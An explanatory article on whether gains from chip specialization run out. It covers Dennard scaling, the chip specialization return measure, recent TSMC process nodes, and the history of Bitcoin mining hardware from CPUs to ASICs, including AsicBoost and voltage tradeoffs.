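# Bitcoin mining chips, video decoders and graphics chips: do gains from specialization run out?

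## How is the gain from specializing a chip told apart from the gain of better transistors?

Chip specialization means fitting a chip's circuits to one task or family of tasks and leaving out whatever the task does not need. A specialized chip can do little besides its intended job, but it does that job faster and with less power and silicon than a general-purpose processor, which can run any program. Engineers have built specialized chips for graphics, video playback, cryptography and neural networks. The first dedicated chip for a task can outperform a general-purpose processor by several orders of magnitude.

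People disagree about what happens after that first jump. Newer versions of a dedicated chip keep improving, often quickly, both because factories supply better transistors and because designers find better ways to use them. A company that remakes last year's design with this year's transistors will sell a better chip even though the design is the same. So when a chip does ten times the work of its predecessor, nearly all of the gain could come from better transistors, and the tenfold figure alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

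### Process nodes and the end of constant-power scaling

Transistors are tiny electrical switches, and a large modern chip holds tens of billions of them. Every two or three years, manufacturers introduce a new generation of production technology, called a process node. Each node is named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre): 130 nm, then 90, 65, 40, 28, 16, 7 and 5 nm, among others. These lengths once matched something measurable on the chip, but they no longer do. The labels now "identify generations of manufacturing technology", according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, an article about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

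For about three decades each new node made transistors smaller, faster and more frugal together. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. A circuit that switches f times a second draws power of roughly

P = C × V² × f

where V is the supply voltage and C the capacitance, the charge the circuit has to move for each volt. Suppose a new node shrinks every length by a factor of 1.4 and engineers lower the voltage by the same factor. Then C falls by 1.4 and V² by about 2, while the shorter transistor switches 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor halves. Twice as many transistors now fit on each square millimetre, so the power per square millimetre stays where it was. The designer gets double the transistors, each 40% faster, on the old power supply and the old cooling. A single switching event costs energy in proportion to C ×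 V², and that has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

This ended in the mid-2000s because supply voltage could no longer fall as quickly. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows steeply as engineers lower the voltage at which it turns on. Eventually the added leakage cancelled the power saved on switching, so supply voltages settled near one volt and have fallen only slowly since. By the same arithmetic, if voltage stays constant, power per transistor no longer halves with each node, while the number of transistors per square millimetre still doubles. Every node would then double the heat from the same area of silicon, and cooling cannot keep up with that for long, so clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz. A large chip now has too little power to run every transistor at full speed at once, and computer architects call the part that has to sit idle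 dark silicon.

Under a fixed power limit, a chip can do more work per second only if each operation takes less energy. Better transistors still reduce that energy, though each new node reduces it by less than earlier nodes did. The other way to reduce it is specialization, which avoids using energy on things the task doesn't need.

### CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, works through a list of instructions. It has to fetch and decode each instruction, find the data, schedule the step and store the result. The computation itself, such as an addition or comparison, uses a small part of the energy.

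A GPU, or graphics processor, spreads that overhead across many small arithmetic units. They carry out the same instruction on different data, so one fetch and one decode serve dozens of operations. This suits pictures, where millions of pixels need the same treatment, and other work that repeats the same steps on large amounts of data.

An FPGA needs no instructions. It is a grid of small logic blocks joined by wires that its owner can reconnect after manufacture, so the task is set by the wiring pattern and data flows through it. The switches that make the wiring changeable take up area and slow the signals down. An ASIC has no such switches because its circuits are fixed at manufacture for one application. This makes it the cheapest of the four per operation but nearly useless for anything else. Its maker also has to recover a large design cost before earning a profit, so ASICs appear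 where demand is high and the task rarely changes.

These four kinds of chip are the platforms a task can run on. The border between general and specialized chips is blurry. The GPU, for example, is a specialized chip that programmers later put to wider use. But moving from CPU towards ASIC always gives up flexibility for efficiency.

The designers of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28 nm ASIC for neural networks, replaced full-precision arithmetic with 8-bit integer multipliers, placed many of them in parallel, and added a separate circuit for one function that neural networks use constantly. Google's engineers reported an 80-fold gain in energy efficiency over CPUs. Using many parallel multipliers is a design choice, but it also takes transistors, and a designer with twice as many transistors can fit twice as many multipliers. Part of the gain that seems to come from design therefore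 depends on having more transistors.

### Three ways to measure a gain

Throughput is the work a chip does per second, measured in hashes for a Bitcoin miner, pixels for a video decoder and frames for a graphics chip. Manufacturers advertise this figure, but it is easy to inflate because two chips together have double the throughput of one.

Performance per area is throughput divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Dividing by area removes the advantage of size, which matters when comparing mining machines because the number and size of their chips vary widely.

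Energy efficiency is the work a chip does per joule of energy. It equals throughput divided by power in watts, because a watt is one joule per second. Miners usually quote the inverse, joules per terahash (J/TH), which is the energy needed for a trillion hashes, so lower is better. Dividing 1,000 by that figure gives gigahashes per joule, so a machine at 20 J/TH computes 50 gigahashes per joule.

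The measures can move in opposite directions on the same chip. If an operator raises the voltage and clock speed, throughput and performance per area go up, but each switching event uses more energy, so efficiency goes down. People who disagree about whether some kind of chip has "stopped improving" are often looking at different measures.

### Dividing out the transistors

The best-known attempt to separate design from manufacturing comes from two computer engineers at Princeton University. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, a paper for that year's IEEE symposium on high-performance computer architecture, proposed a measure they named chip specialization return, or CSR:

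CSR = measured gain ÷ gain expected from the physical chip alone

The designers' contribution is the chip's measured improvement on a task, divided by an estimate of how much it should have improved just from having more transistors, faster ones, or ones that use less energy.

In a post for SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the two compare the problem to a race in which one person rides a bicycle and the other drives a Lamborghini. The finishing times are accurate, but they are poor evidence of the contestants' ability. The post also gives the example of a new accelerator with twice the arithmetic throughput of its rival and perhaps four times the transistors. If nothing else differs, the new chip's CSR is half its rival's, because although it is faster, it gets half as much throughput from each transistor.

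Bitcoin mining provides a worked example. Miners compute one fixed function, SHA-256, over and over, so hashes are easy to count. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared the hashes per second per square millimetre of mining ASICs introduced between late 2012 and mid-2016, on nodes from 130 nm down to 16 nm. Performance on this measure rose by a factor of 510, while the transistors' own potential rose by a factor of 307. Dividing the first by the second gives a chip specialization return (CSR) of about 1.7.

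It helps to put this in doublings. A 510-fold rise is nine doublings, near enough. Transistors account for a little over eight of them, and everything the designers did in those years for less than one. CSR also did not rise at all in the last two years of the series. (Elsewhere the same paper gives rounder figures for mining ASICs, almost 600 times for performance and 300 for the physical chip, which makes CSR about 2. The picture is the same.)

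CSR includes more than the gain from specialization. Fuchs and Wentzlaff list four things that affect it: the algorithm, the programming framework, the platform, and the engineering of the chip. A better compiler raises CSR, and so does a mathematical shortcut that skips half the work. Moving a task from an FPGA to an ASIC raises it a lot. CSR is the gain left over after the transistors' share is removed, so any error in estimating that share also makes CSR wrong.

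CSR can only compare one chip with another, because the physical potential in its denominator has no natural unit. For any two chips, the ratio of their measured gains equals the ratio of their CSRs times the ratio of their physical potentials. Every CSR figure is therefore relative to a baseline, usually the oldest or weakest chip in the set.

### Estimating what the transistors alone should deliver

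To estimate the denominator, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and used them to build a model that ignores the chip's task. It predicts throughput or energy efficiency, relative to a reference chip, from the process node, the die size (the area of the silicon) or transistor count, the clock frequency and the power limit.

The model first estimates how many transistors the chip has, because makers of specialized chips often do not publish the number. The datasheets give a curve:

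transistors ≈ 4.99 billion × (area ÷ node²)^0.877

with area in square millimetres and the node in nanometres. The exponent is below 1, so doubling the area adds about 84% more transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff put the shortfall down to the difficulty of filling a big, complicated chip completely.

A second set of curves relates a chip's power budget to the number of transistors it can keep busy, multiplied by its clock speed. For the newest group of nodes, 10 nm to 5 nm, this product is about 2.15 × power^0.402, with transistors in billions, clock speed in gigahertz and power in watts. Doubling the power budget of such a chip keeps only about a third more transistors active at the same clock speed. On the 55 nm to 40 nm nodes, where the exponent is 0.869, the same doubling kept over 80% more active. The lower exponent on the newer nodes reflects the end of Dennard scaling.

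By the first formula, a very large chip of 800 square millimetres at 5 nm has about 104 billion transistors. By the second, only about 32 billion of them, or three in ten, can run at 1 GHz within a limit of 800 watts. This agrees with the paper's own result for the chip, which is that its throughput would be about 1,000 times that of a small 45 nm reference chip without a power limit, but about 300 times with the 800-watt limit. If the model left out the power limit, it would overestimate the potential of large new chips and therefore underestimate the gain from their design.

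The model takes the rest from published equations for how speed, voltage, capacitance and leakage change from node to node. For 5 nm chips, which were not yet on sale, it relies on a 2017 industry roadmap.

### The plateau, and the assumption that 5 nm would be the last node

Fuchs and Wentzlaff used this model to examine mining chips, video decoders, graphics processors and neural networks running on FPGAs. They concluded that moving to a new platform brings a large, one-time jump in CSR, after which CSR stays flat or even falls in mature fields. In a young field such as neural networks, it was still rising. Their explanation is that a settled problem has a limited number of good layouts on a given amount of silicon.

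If gains from specialization do run out, a dedicated chip in a mature field improves only as fast as its transistors do. Here, the "process rate" is the yearly improvement a design would get from newer nodes alone, and a "plateau" is a period of flat CSR. The claim to test is that mining, video and graphics chips all reached a plateau and have since improved at about the process rate.

If transistors stopped improving altogether, a field whose gains from specialization had levelled off would have no source of further improvement. The paper calls this limit the accelerator wall, and takes its title from it. To estimate the limit, Fuchs and Wentzlaff took the best chips in each field and fitted both a straight line and a flatter logarithmic curve to the relation between physical potential and measured performance. They then extended each to the best chip that the final generation of transistors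 would allow. The remaining room for improvement ranged from 1.2 times to 130 times, depending on the field, the measure and the curve. The prediction is weak in some fields because the range is so wide, but the range is much narrower in others.

The 2019 paper assumed that 5 nm would be the final node, following the roadmaps of the day. But TSMC says it began volume production of 5 nm chips in 2020 and has since added two more nodes. The revenue shares below are for the third quarter of 2026 and come from The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026).

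| Node | Volume production at TSMC | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 10% |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 28% |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 33% |
| 2 nm | late 2025 | 8% |

Nodes beyond the supposed last one thus bring in 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and the 2 nm share was only 3% one quarter earlier, according to Market Business News. Intel also sells processors made on its 18A process, and Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) reports strong interest in them. According to a post on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, high-volume production of 18A began in the same quarter as that of TSMC's 2 nm, and Samsung's progress at 2 nm is hard to judge because Samsung defines high volume differently. The post is weak evidence on timing, but the products certainly exist.

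TSMC has declared its A16 technology ready for production in 2026, with large-scale output due around the end of the year, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*, a Chinese report on the company's November roadmap. A16 is a variant of TSMC's 2 nm technology that delivers power through the back of the chip. The next full node, A14, should reach mass production in the second half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026).

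The gains from each new process have become small, however. TSMC promises that chips made on A14 will run 14% faster than those on N2P, the improved version of its 2 nm process, at the same power, or use 23% less power at the same speed. The second figure means about 1.3 times as much work per joule, whereas a full node under Dennard scaling brought about 2.7 times. Memory has gained less than logic. The density of on-chip memory cells rose by 6% from TSMC's 5 nm process to its main 3 nm one and by 11% from there to 2 nm, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, although TSMC expects A14 to add a further 28%. A chip that is mostly memory has therefore gained less from recent nodes than one that is nearly all logic, so even the gain from better transistors depends on the kind of chip.

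The mistake about 5 nm weakens the case for the plateau less than the case for the wall. Fuchs and Wentzlaff calculated their ceilings for 5 nm chips, so a 3 nm chip that exceeds its ceiling does not by itself refute them. Dividing the chip's gain by the gain from its newer transistors leaves the gain from specialization. If that is close to 1, the plateau held and only the date of the wall was wrong. A result well above 1 would mean that designers found improvements in a mature field that Fuchs and Wentzlaff did not expect in 2019.

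## How did Bitcoin mining move from ordinary processors to dedicated chips?

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has run since January 2009 without a bank or other central operator. Its users share one public ledger of payments, and about every ten minutes one computer adds a batch of new payments, called a block. Computers compete to add the next block because the winner collects newly created bitcoins (50 per block at first, 25 from late 2012 and 12.5 by 2017). This competition is called mining. A miner repeats one short calculation with slightly different inputs until it happens to get a winning result, so income depends on how many attempts the hardware makes per second and how much electricity each attempt takes.

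Between 2009 and early 2013, miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then FPGAs, then ASICs. The calculation stayed the same throughout, so mining shows unusually clearly how much is gained by changing platform. The fullest account of the hardware is *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (2017) by Michael Taylor, a computer engineer at the University of Washington. He drew much of his information from a miners' forum with more than half a million posts, so some of his figures are hobbyists' own measurements.

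### One attempt at a block

The input to the calculation is the block header, a string of 640 bits that identifies the proposed block. Courtois, Grajek and Naik (2013), in *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining*, list its six fields:

| Field | Bits | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the rules | 32 | Almost never |
| Hash of the previous block | 256 | With each new block |
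| Merkle root, a hash that summarizes the block's payments | 256 | When the miner alters the block's contents |
| Timestamp | 32 | As time passes |
| Target, in compressed form | 32 | About every two weeks |
| Nonce | 32 | At every attempt |

The nonce is a number with no meaning of its own, which the miner can choose freely. One attempt goes like this:

1. Put the next nonce into the header.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the header, which is a number of 256 bits.
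3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of that number.
4. Compare the result with the target. If it is smaller, the miner has won and broadcasts the block. If not, return to step 1.

A small change in the input changes the whole output unpredictably, and nobody has published a practical way to find a nonce by working backwards from the desired result. Miners therefore try nonces one after another. In October 2013, about one attempt in 2^60 (a billion billion) succeeded.

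A 32-bit nonce has only 4.3 billion values, so a miner usually runs out of them before finding a block. The miner then changes something else in the block, such as the payment that awards the new bitcoins, which gives a new Merkle root and another 4.3 billion attempts. A CPU making 33 million attempts per second needed a new Merkle root every 130 seconds, while one of the first ASIC machines, making 66 billion per second, needed one about every 0.07 seconds.

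SHA-256 processes its input in pieces of 512 bits. For each piece, it mixes eight 32-bit words in 64 rounds. Each round combines the eight words with one word derived from the piece and one fixed constant, using additions, rotations and simple bitwise operations. (A rotation shifts the bits along a word and returns those that fall off one end to the other.) The round computes two new words and moves six of the existing ones along one place. Each round needs the output of the previous one, so extra hardware does little to speed up a single attempt.

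The result for one nonce is almost no help with the next, so a thousand circuits can try a thousand nonces at the same time. Mining gets faster in proportion to the number of circuits, and the best chip is the one that makes the most attempts per joule or per dollar.

### The midstate and the unrolled pipeline

The header is longer than 512 bits, so the first hash has to process it in two pieces. The second hash has a 256-bit input and needs only one, so each attempt takes three runs of 64 rounds. But the nonce is at the end of the header, in the second piece. The first piece contains the version, the previous block's hash and most of the Merkle root, none of which changes while the miner works through the nonces. The miner can therefore run the 64 rounds for that piece once, store the eight words that come out (the midstate), and start every attempt from there.

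Using the midstate cuts the work from three runs to two, or 128 rounds. Courtois and colleagues later reduced it to the equivalent of 1.89 runs by skipping rounds that most attempts don't need. The midstate saving is a mathematical shortcut that works on any hardware, and Taylor describes it as a simple optimization for CPU mining software, so it doesn't explain why one platform beat another.

The unrolled pipeline, however, needs hardware that the designer can lay out freely. A CPU performs the 128 rounds by looping through the same instructions. A hardware designer can instead build 128 circuits in a row, one for each round, with registers between them to hold the intermediate results. On every tick of the clock, each circuit completes its round for one nonce and passes the result to the next circuit. Each nonce takes 128 ticks to get through, but the pipeline holds 128 nonces at once,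 so it finishes one attempt on every tick.

By Taylor's figures, an FPGA with a 216 MHz clock computed 215 million hashes per second (MH/s), almost exactly one per clock cycle. Six CPU cores running at 4 GHz computed 33 MH/s. Together, those cores run through 24 billion cycles per second, so each hash took more than 700 cycles.

A full pipeline takes a lot of silicon because its registers carry the running hash and the 512-bit piece from stage to stage, nearly 100,000 bits in all. It also produces a lot of heat because the data look random, so around half the logic switches on every clock tick. Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues (*ASIC Clouds*, 2016) designed such a pipeline for a 28 nm process and calculated that it would draw 2 watts per square millimetre at the normal voltage. A 300-square-millimetre chip covered with these pipelines would need 600 watts.

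### What each platform stopped wasting energy on

The table below gives each platform's energy use in joules per terahash (J/TH), which is its power in watts divided by its speed in terahashes per second. A CPU at 33 MH/s, for example, computes 0.000033 terahashes per second. The CPU and the Nvidia card are assumed to draw their makers' rated power, and the higher wattage for the AMD card comes from Magaki and colleagues. The other wattages and all the speeds come from Taylor.

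| Hardware | Node | Speed | Power | Watts ÷ TH/s | J/TH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU: six-core Intel Core i7-990X | 32 nm | 33 MH/s | 130 W (assumed) | 130 ÷ 0.000033 | 3,900,000 |
| GPU: Nvidia GTX 570 | 40 nm | 155 MH/s | 219 W (assumed) | 219 ÷ 0.000155 | 1,400,000 |
| GPU: AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 28 nm | 675 MH/s | 200 to 285 W | 200 to 285 ÷ 0.000675 | 300,000 to 420,000 |
| FPGA: board with four Xilinx Spartan-6 chips | 45 nm | 860 MH/s | 39 W | 39 ÷ 0.00086 | 45,000 |
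| ASIC: ASICMiner, one chip on a USB stick | 130 nm | 330 MH/s | 2.5 W | 2.5 ÷ 0.00033 | 7,600 |
| ASIC: Avalon, whole machine | 110 nm | 66 GH/s | 600 W | 600 ÷ 0.066 | 9,100 |
| ASIC: Butterfly Labs Jalapeno | 65 nm | 4.5 GH/s | 30 W | 30 ÷ 0.0045 | 6,700 |

The CPU row is the least certain. Magaki and colleagues give 310 watts and 130 MH/s for a machine with two slightly newer Intel processors, or 2.4 million J/TH. Courtois and colleagues calculated about 4 million for a cheaper Intel model. In both cases, most of the energy goes to things other than hashing. A CPU uses energy to handle instructions, and its cores also have circuits that reorder instructions to run irregular programs faster. Mining is extremely regular, so those circuits use energy but contribute almost nothing. The CPU reached 33 MH/s only after programmers used instructions that apply one operation to several numbers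 at once.

GPUs take that idea much further. Mining software for GPUs came out in September and October 2010, and anyone who could assemble a PC could use it. Miners soon hung five graphics cards above one cheap motherboard with as little memory as possible, which spread the cost of one computer across five cards. They also ran the cards faster than the makers intended. *Bitcoin Mining*, a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, explains why the resulting errors didn't matter much. A faulty hash spoils only one attempt, so a card that runs 50% faster and gets 30% of its hashes wrong still produces 5% more correct hashes (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). But a GPU still has to fetch instructions, and its graphics circuits are no use for mining.

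FPGA miners, which appeared in June 2011, implemented the unrolled pipeline as a wiring pattern instead of running instructions. Rotating by a fixed distance needed no logic, only wires to different positions. FPGAs were less good at 32-bit additions, which SHA-256 also uses heavily. Hobbyists designed boards without the memory and connections that ordinary computers need, and spent the money on power supply and cooling instead. The 39 watts in the table may make these boards look slightly more efficient than they were, since Taylor elsewhere gives 60 watts for a miner with four such chips, or 70,000 J/TH. Courtois and colleagues report about 50,000 J/TH for another board with 45 nm FPGAs. Overall, Taylor puts FPGAs at up to five times the efficiency of GPUs.

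An ASIC also omits the switches that make an FPGA's wiring changeable. ASICMiner, which three Chinese founders started in July 2012, had its first chips by the end of December. Avalon, another Chinese company, delivered the first ASIC mining machine to a customer on 30 January 2013. The teams were in a hurry and based their chips loosely on FPGA miners. ASICMiner's chip computed one hash per tick, like the FPGAs, but used between a ninth and a sixth of their energy. Since the pipeline had changed so little, most of that gain must have come from making the wiring permanent.

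The three ASICs are closer together than their nodes would suggest. Part of the reason is that the Avalon figure covers a whole machine and the ASICMiner figure covers one small stick. Sources also disagree about Avalon: the blogger mrb, in *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, put its power at about 440 watts, which would mean 6,700 J/TH. Butterfly Labs, an American company, had the newest process of the three but got little from it. Its chip used four to eight times as much power as the company had expected, and the Jalapeno, its smallest machine, needed two chips to reach the speed promised for one. (Taylor puts it at "close to 6 W per GH/s", or 6,000 J/TH, slightly better than the 30 watts in the table imply.)

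Courtois and colleagues wrote in October 2013 that mining had become nearly 10,000 times as energy-efficient since 2009, improving from 4,000 watts per GH/s to 0.35. This is the largest gain in this history, but it should be treated with caution because the 0.35 figure came from a pre-order announcement for machines due the following month. The ASICs that miners received in early 2013 were about 400 to 600 times as energy-efficient as the CPU in the table.

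### Better chips on older nodes

Newer transistors cannot explain the gains after the GPU. The best GPU in the table was a 28 nm chip. The FPGAs that used less energy per hash were 45 nm chips, and the ASICs that used even less were 130, 110 and 65 nm chips. Both the FPGAs and the ASICs had older transistors, which needed more energy each time they switched.

Bitcoin chip makers did this because old nodes are cheap. Before receiving any chips, a customer has to pay for a set of masks, the patterns a factory uses to print a chip's circuits. Taylor puts the masks for Butterfly Labs' 65 nm chip at $500,000. At 28 nm they cost about $1.5 million, according to Magaki and colleagues. ASICMiner raised only about $160,000 in its online share sale. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how hobbyists organized and paid for this industry themselves. A passage from the paper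 on the Bitcoin Wiki contrasts their tiny budgets with the $100 million or more that a modern chip project was said to cost.

ASICMiner's 130 nm chip used 40 to 55 times less energy per hash than the 28 nm AMD card, depending on which wattage is right for the card. (Taylor says 40.) The chip's advantage if it had also been made at 28 nm can be roughly estimated from switching energy, which is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Voltage would barely change, because ASICMiner's chip ran at 1.05 volts, about the normal voltage for a 28 nm chip too. Capacitance falls roughly in line with the circuit's dimensions, so it would drop by a factor of about 4.6 (130 ÷ 28). At 28 nm, the same ASIC should therefore have been something like 180 to 250 times as efficient as the AMD card.

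The pipeline that Magaki and colleagues designed gives a second estimate. It occupies 0.66 square millimetres at 28 nm and computes 830 million hashes per second at 1 volt. At 2 watts per square millimetre, it would use about 1,600 J/TH, making it 190 to 260 times more efficient than the AMD card on the same node. The two estimates agree closely, though both are crude. The second could be optimistic because it comes from a simulated layout and leaves out losses in the power supply. But companies sold 28 nm miners that used about 700 to somewhat over 1,100 J/TH, which suggests that a factor of 200 is, if anything, too low for an ASIC on that node.

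So changing from a GPU to an ASIC improved energy efficiency by a factor of around 200 on equal transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured a much smaller later design gain among ASICs, a CSR of about 1.7 up to mid-2016. Their figure is based on hashes per second per square millimetre, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for the choice of measure to explain all of it.

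### Why older hardware stopped paying

A faster machine doesn't make the Bitcoin system produce more bitcoins. Every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, the software resets the difficulty, a number that determines how small a winning hash has to be:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time taken by the last 2,016 blocks)

Finding a block takes about 4.3 billion × difficulty attempts on average. If miners double their combined speed, the 2,016 blocks arrive in one week instead of two, the difficulty doubles, and blocks go back to one every ten minutes. Each miner's expected share of the reward equals their share of the world's hashing speed. Someone who keeps running the same machine therefore earns fewer bitcoins as others buy faster machines, while their electricity bill stays the same.

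The difficulty started at 1 in 2009, when a handful of CPU cores could find a block every ten minutes. By 22 October 2013 it was about 268 million, and the CPU in the table would have needed 1,100 years on average to find one block, and an Avalon machine about 200 days. Since late 2010, small miners had been joining pools, whose members mine together and divide the rewards, so they received small, frequent payments instead of waiting to find a block themselves. Pools make income steadier but don't increase it, so a machine whose electricity cost more than its share of the reward still lost money.

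Miners can express the point at which a machine becomes unprofitable in J/TH. The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index's *Methodology* uses a profitability threshold, which is the highest energy per hash at which a machine still pays for its electricity:

threshold in J/TH = revenue per terahash ÷ price of one joule

Two sets of figures from Courtois and colleagues are enough to calculate the threshold before and after the first big wave of ASICs. In April 2013, close to the top of a price bubble, miners worldwide computed about 60 terahashes per second and took in roughly $850,000 a day ($700,000 in profit and $150,000 for electricity). By 22 October, they were computing 3,000 terahashes per second and earning 3,600 bitcoins a day, worth nearly $200 each. The thresholds below use two electricity prices, the Cambridge index's default of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the 20 cents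 that Taylor assumes.

| | April 2013 | 22 October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| World hashing speed | 60 TH/s | 3,000 TH/s |
| Revenue of all miners per day | about $850,000 | about $720,000 |
| Revenue per terahash | 16 cents | 0.28 cents |
| Threshold at 5 cents per kWh | 12 million J/TH | 200,000 J/TH |
| Threshold at 20 cents per kWh | 3 million J/TH | 50,000 J/TH |

In April even a CPU at 3.9 million J/TH could cover its electricity cost at the lower price, and GPUs made money at either price. Six months later the AMD card lost money at both. The FPGA board, at 45,000 J/TH, just about broke even at 20 cents, and would have lost money at that price if it actually drew 60 watts. All three ASICs were still far below the threshold. These calculations leave out cooling and repairs, which would have made the older machines unprofitable somewhat sooner. Some owners keep mining at a loss in case the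 price recovers, so the Cambridge researchers smooth their threshold over 14 days.

The month after the first ASIC machines started work, IEEE Spectrum's *The Bitcoin Arms Race Is On* reported that these machines could raise the network's speed to 50 times the previous year's and halve its electricity use. The speed rose 50-fold in only six months, and electricity use probably fell. Courtois and colleagues estimated a drop from 982 megawatt-hours a day in April to 230 in October, assuming that the average miner was as efficient as a Butterfly Labs machine at 3.2 watts per GH/s. Using Taylor's figure of about 6 watts instead gives 430 megawatt-hours a day for October, still less than half of April's total.

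FPGAs did not replace GPUs before ASICs arrived because they cost too much to buy. The four-chip FPGA board cost $1,060, or about $1,230 per GH/s, while the AMD GPU cost $450, or about $670 per GH/s. An FPGA owner needed a year or two of lower electricity bills to make up the difference, and ASICs arrived a year and a half after the first open-source FPGA miners. The first Avalon ASIC machines sold for $1,299 each, or $20 per GH/s, and were both cheaper for their speed and more efficient than the earlier hardware.

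Delivery dates mattered almost as much as the price. Up to 2017, mining difficulty grew by an average of 13.7% every two weeks, or 28-fold a year. At that rate, Taylor calculates, a machine earns 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and 25% in the next three. If it arrives six months late, its starting income is less than a fifth of what its buyer expected. Butterfly Labs took its first orders in June 2012 and planned to ship that November, but needed nearly a year to clear the backlog, so some customers who had paid early missed the most profitable months.

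By then the first ASICs were becoming outdated. They had only needed to beat GPUs, which even a hurried design on a 130 nm process could do. New mining chips released after 2013 had to beat other ASICs, and by 2017 Taylor had counted more than 37 separate attempts.

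## What could designers still improve once mining had its own chips?

Every mining ASIC has to compute the same double SHA-256 hash, because the network rejects a block hashed in any other way. Designers can still improve on a competitor's chip by removing work from each attempt without changing its result, or by making each step use less energy, mostly by lowering the voltage.

### AsicBoost

Each of the 64 rounds in a SHA-256 run uses its own 32-bit word, but a piece of input contains only 16. A circuit called the message expander computes the other 48 from those 16, and the full list of 64 is called the message schedule. Another circuit, the compressor, carries out the rounds. Once the miner has stored the midstate, each attempt takes two SHA-256 runs, so it needs two expansions and two compressions. These four jobs are about equal in size.

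Timo Hanke, who also co-wrote a technical paper on an early mining chip named Goldstrike 1, worked out with Sergio Demian Lerner how to avoid most of the first expansion. As Hanke (2016), in *AsicBoost*, explains, the first message schedule depends only on the second piece of the block header. That piece contains the last 32 bits of the Merkle root, the timestamp, the target, the nonce and some fixed padding. If two headers agree in all of these, their message schedules are identical, even though their midstates differ. The method uses this as follows:

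1. Software outside the chip prepares several headers that differ only in the first piece, and computes a midstate for each.
2. The chip takes one nonce and computes the message schedule once.
3. It runs the first compression separately from each midstate, using the same schedule every time.
4. It completes the second hash for each result, then moves to the next nonce.

Headers cannot share the other three jobs. The first compression starts from a different midstate for each header, so its output, which is the input to the second hash, also differs.

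If the first expansion makes up a share x of the work and n headers use the same schedule, then

saving = x × (n − 1) ÷ n

With x at 25%, two headers save 12.5% of the work, four save 18.75%, five save 20% and sixteen save 23.4%. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also put the saving at about 20%, which gives 1.25 times as many hashes per joule. The saving stays below 25% with any number of headers, because the chip still has to do the other three jobs in full. A company saves 20% of the work when it first builds AsicBoost into a chip. Its next chip can keep that saving but can add at most five percentage points to it.

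The miner also needs suitable headers. One way to find them is to compute many Merkle roots and keep those that match in their last 32 bits. About 77,000 random roots give an even chance of a matching pair. Changing spare bits elsewhere in the first piece is much easier because it needs no search. Hanke noted in 2016 that the Bitcoin rules set aside no such bits, but miners later used part of the version field.

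On the chip, several hashing cores can share one expander, which saves both silicon and energy. Alternatively, each core can have its own expander and keep its output fixed while the compressor works through the midstates, which saves energy but not silicon. Besides Hanke and Lerner, Kheterpal (2016) also describes cores that share the logic for message words, in a patent application.

### Skipping rounds

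A chip can also skip a few rounds at the start and end of the calculation. The nonce is the fourth word of the second piece, so the first three rounds give the same result for every nonce and the miner can compute them in advance. At the end, most of the words in a round's output are copies from earlier rounds, so the chip can detect a failed attempt and stop before the last round.

Courtois and colleagues saved about seven of the 128 rounds this way, plus many single additions, for a total of 5.5% beyond the midstate saving. Hanke cites a master's thesis that put all the shortcuts before AsicBoost at 7%. Intel removed eight rounds from Bonanza Mine, the mining chip it presented at the 2022 International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC). This made the hashing engines about 8% smaller, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Unveils BonanzaMine, A Bitcoin Accelerator ASIC* (2022). So engineers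 found nearly the whole of this saving by 2013, and Intel's designers got little more out of it nine years later. (KnCMiner, a Swedish manufacturer, claimed on internet forums that its optimizations saved about 30%. Since the midstate alone saves a third, the claim may not describe much more than that.)

### Lower voltage and more silicon

Switching energy varies with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. But transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so the clock has to slow down and the same area of silicon computes fewer hashes per second. A miner can make up for this with more silicon because hash attempts are independent of each other.

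Magaki and colleagues simulated air-cooled servers filled with their 28 nm mining pipelines, at voltages from 0.40 V upward in steps of 0.01 V. The table below shows three of these servers, scaled to 1 TH/s. At that speed, power in watts is numerically equal to energy in J/TH.

| For 1 TH/s | Cheapest to build | Lowest total cost | Least energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.62 V | 0.49 V | 0.40 V |
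| Clock speed | 465 MHz | 202 MHz | 70 MHz |
| Silicon | 1,420 mm² | 3,270 mm² | 9,420 mm² |
| Power | 788 W | 508 W | 368 W |
| Cost of the hardware | $833 | $1,076 | $2,490 |
| Total cost of ownership | $4,057 | $3,218 | $4,235 |

Lowering the voltage from 0.62 V to 0.49 V reduces its square by a factor of 1.6 and the power by nearly as much, 1.55, but takes 2.3 times as much silicon. The next step, to 0.40 V, reduces power by a factor of only 1.4 and takes 2.9 times as much silicon. The tradeoff worsens partly because a slower clock means more leakage for each hash. Transistors also slow down sharply as the voltage nears the threshold at which they turn on.

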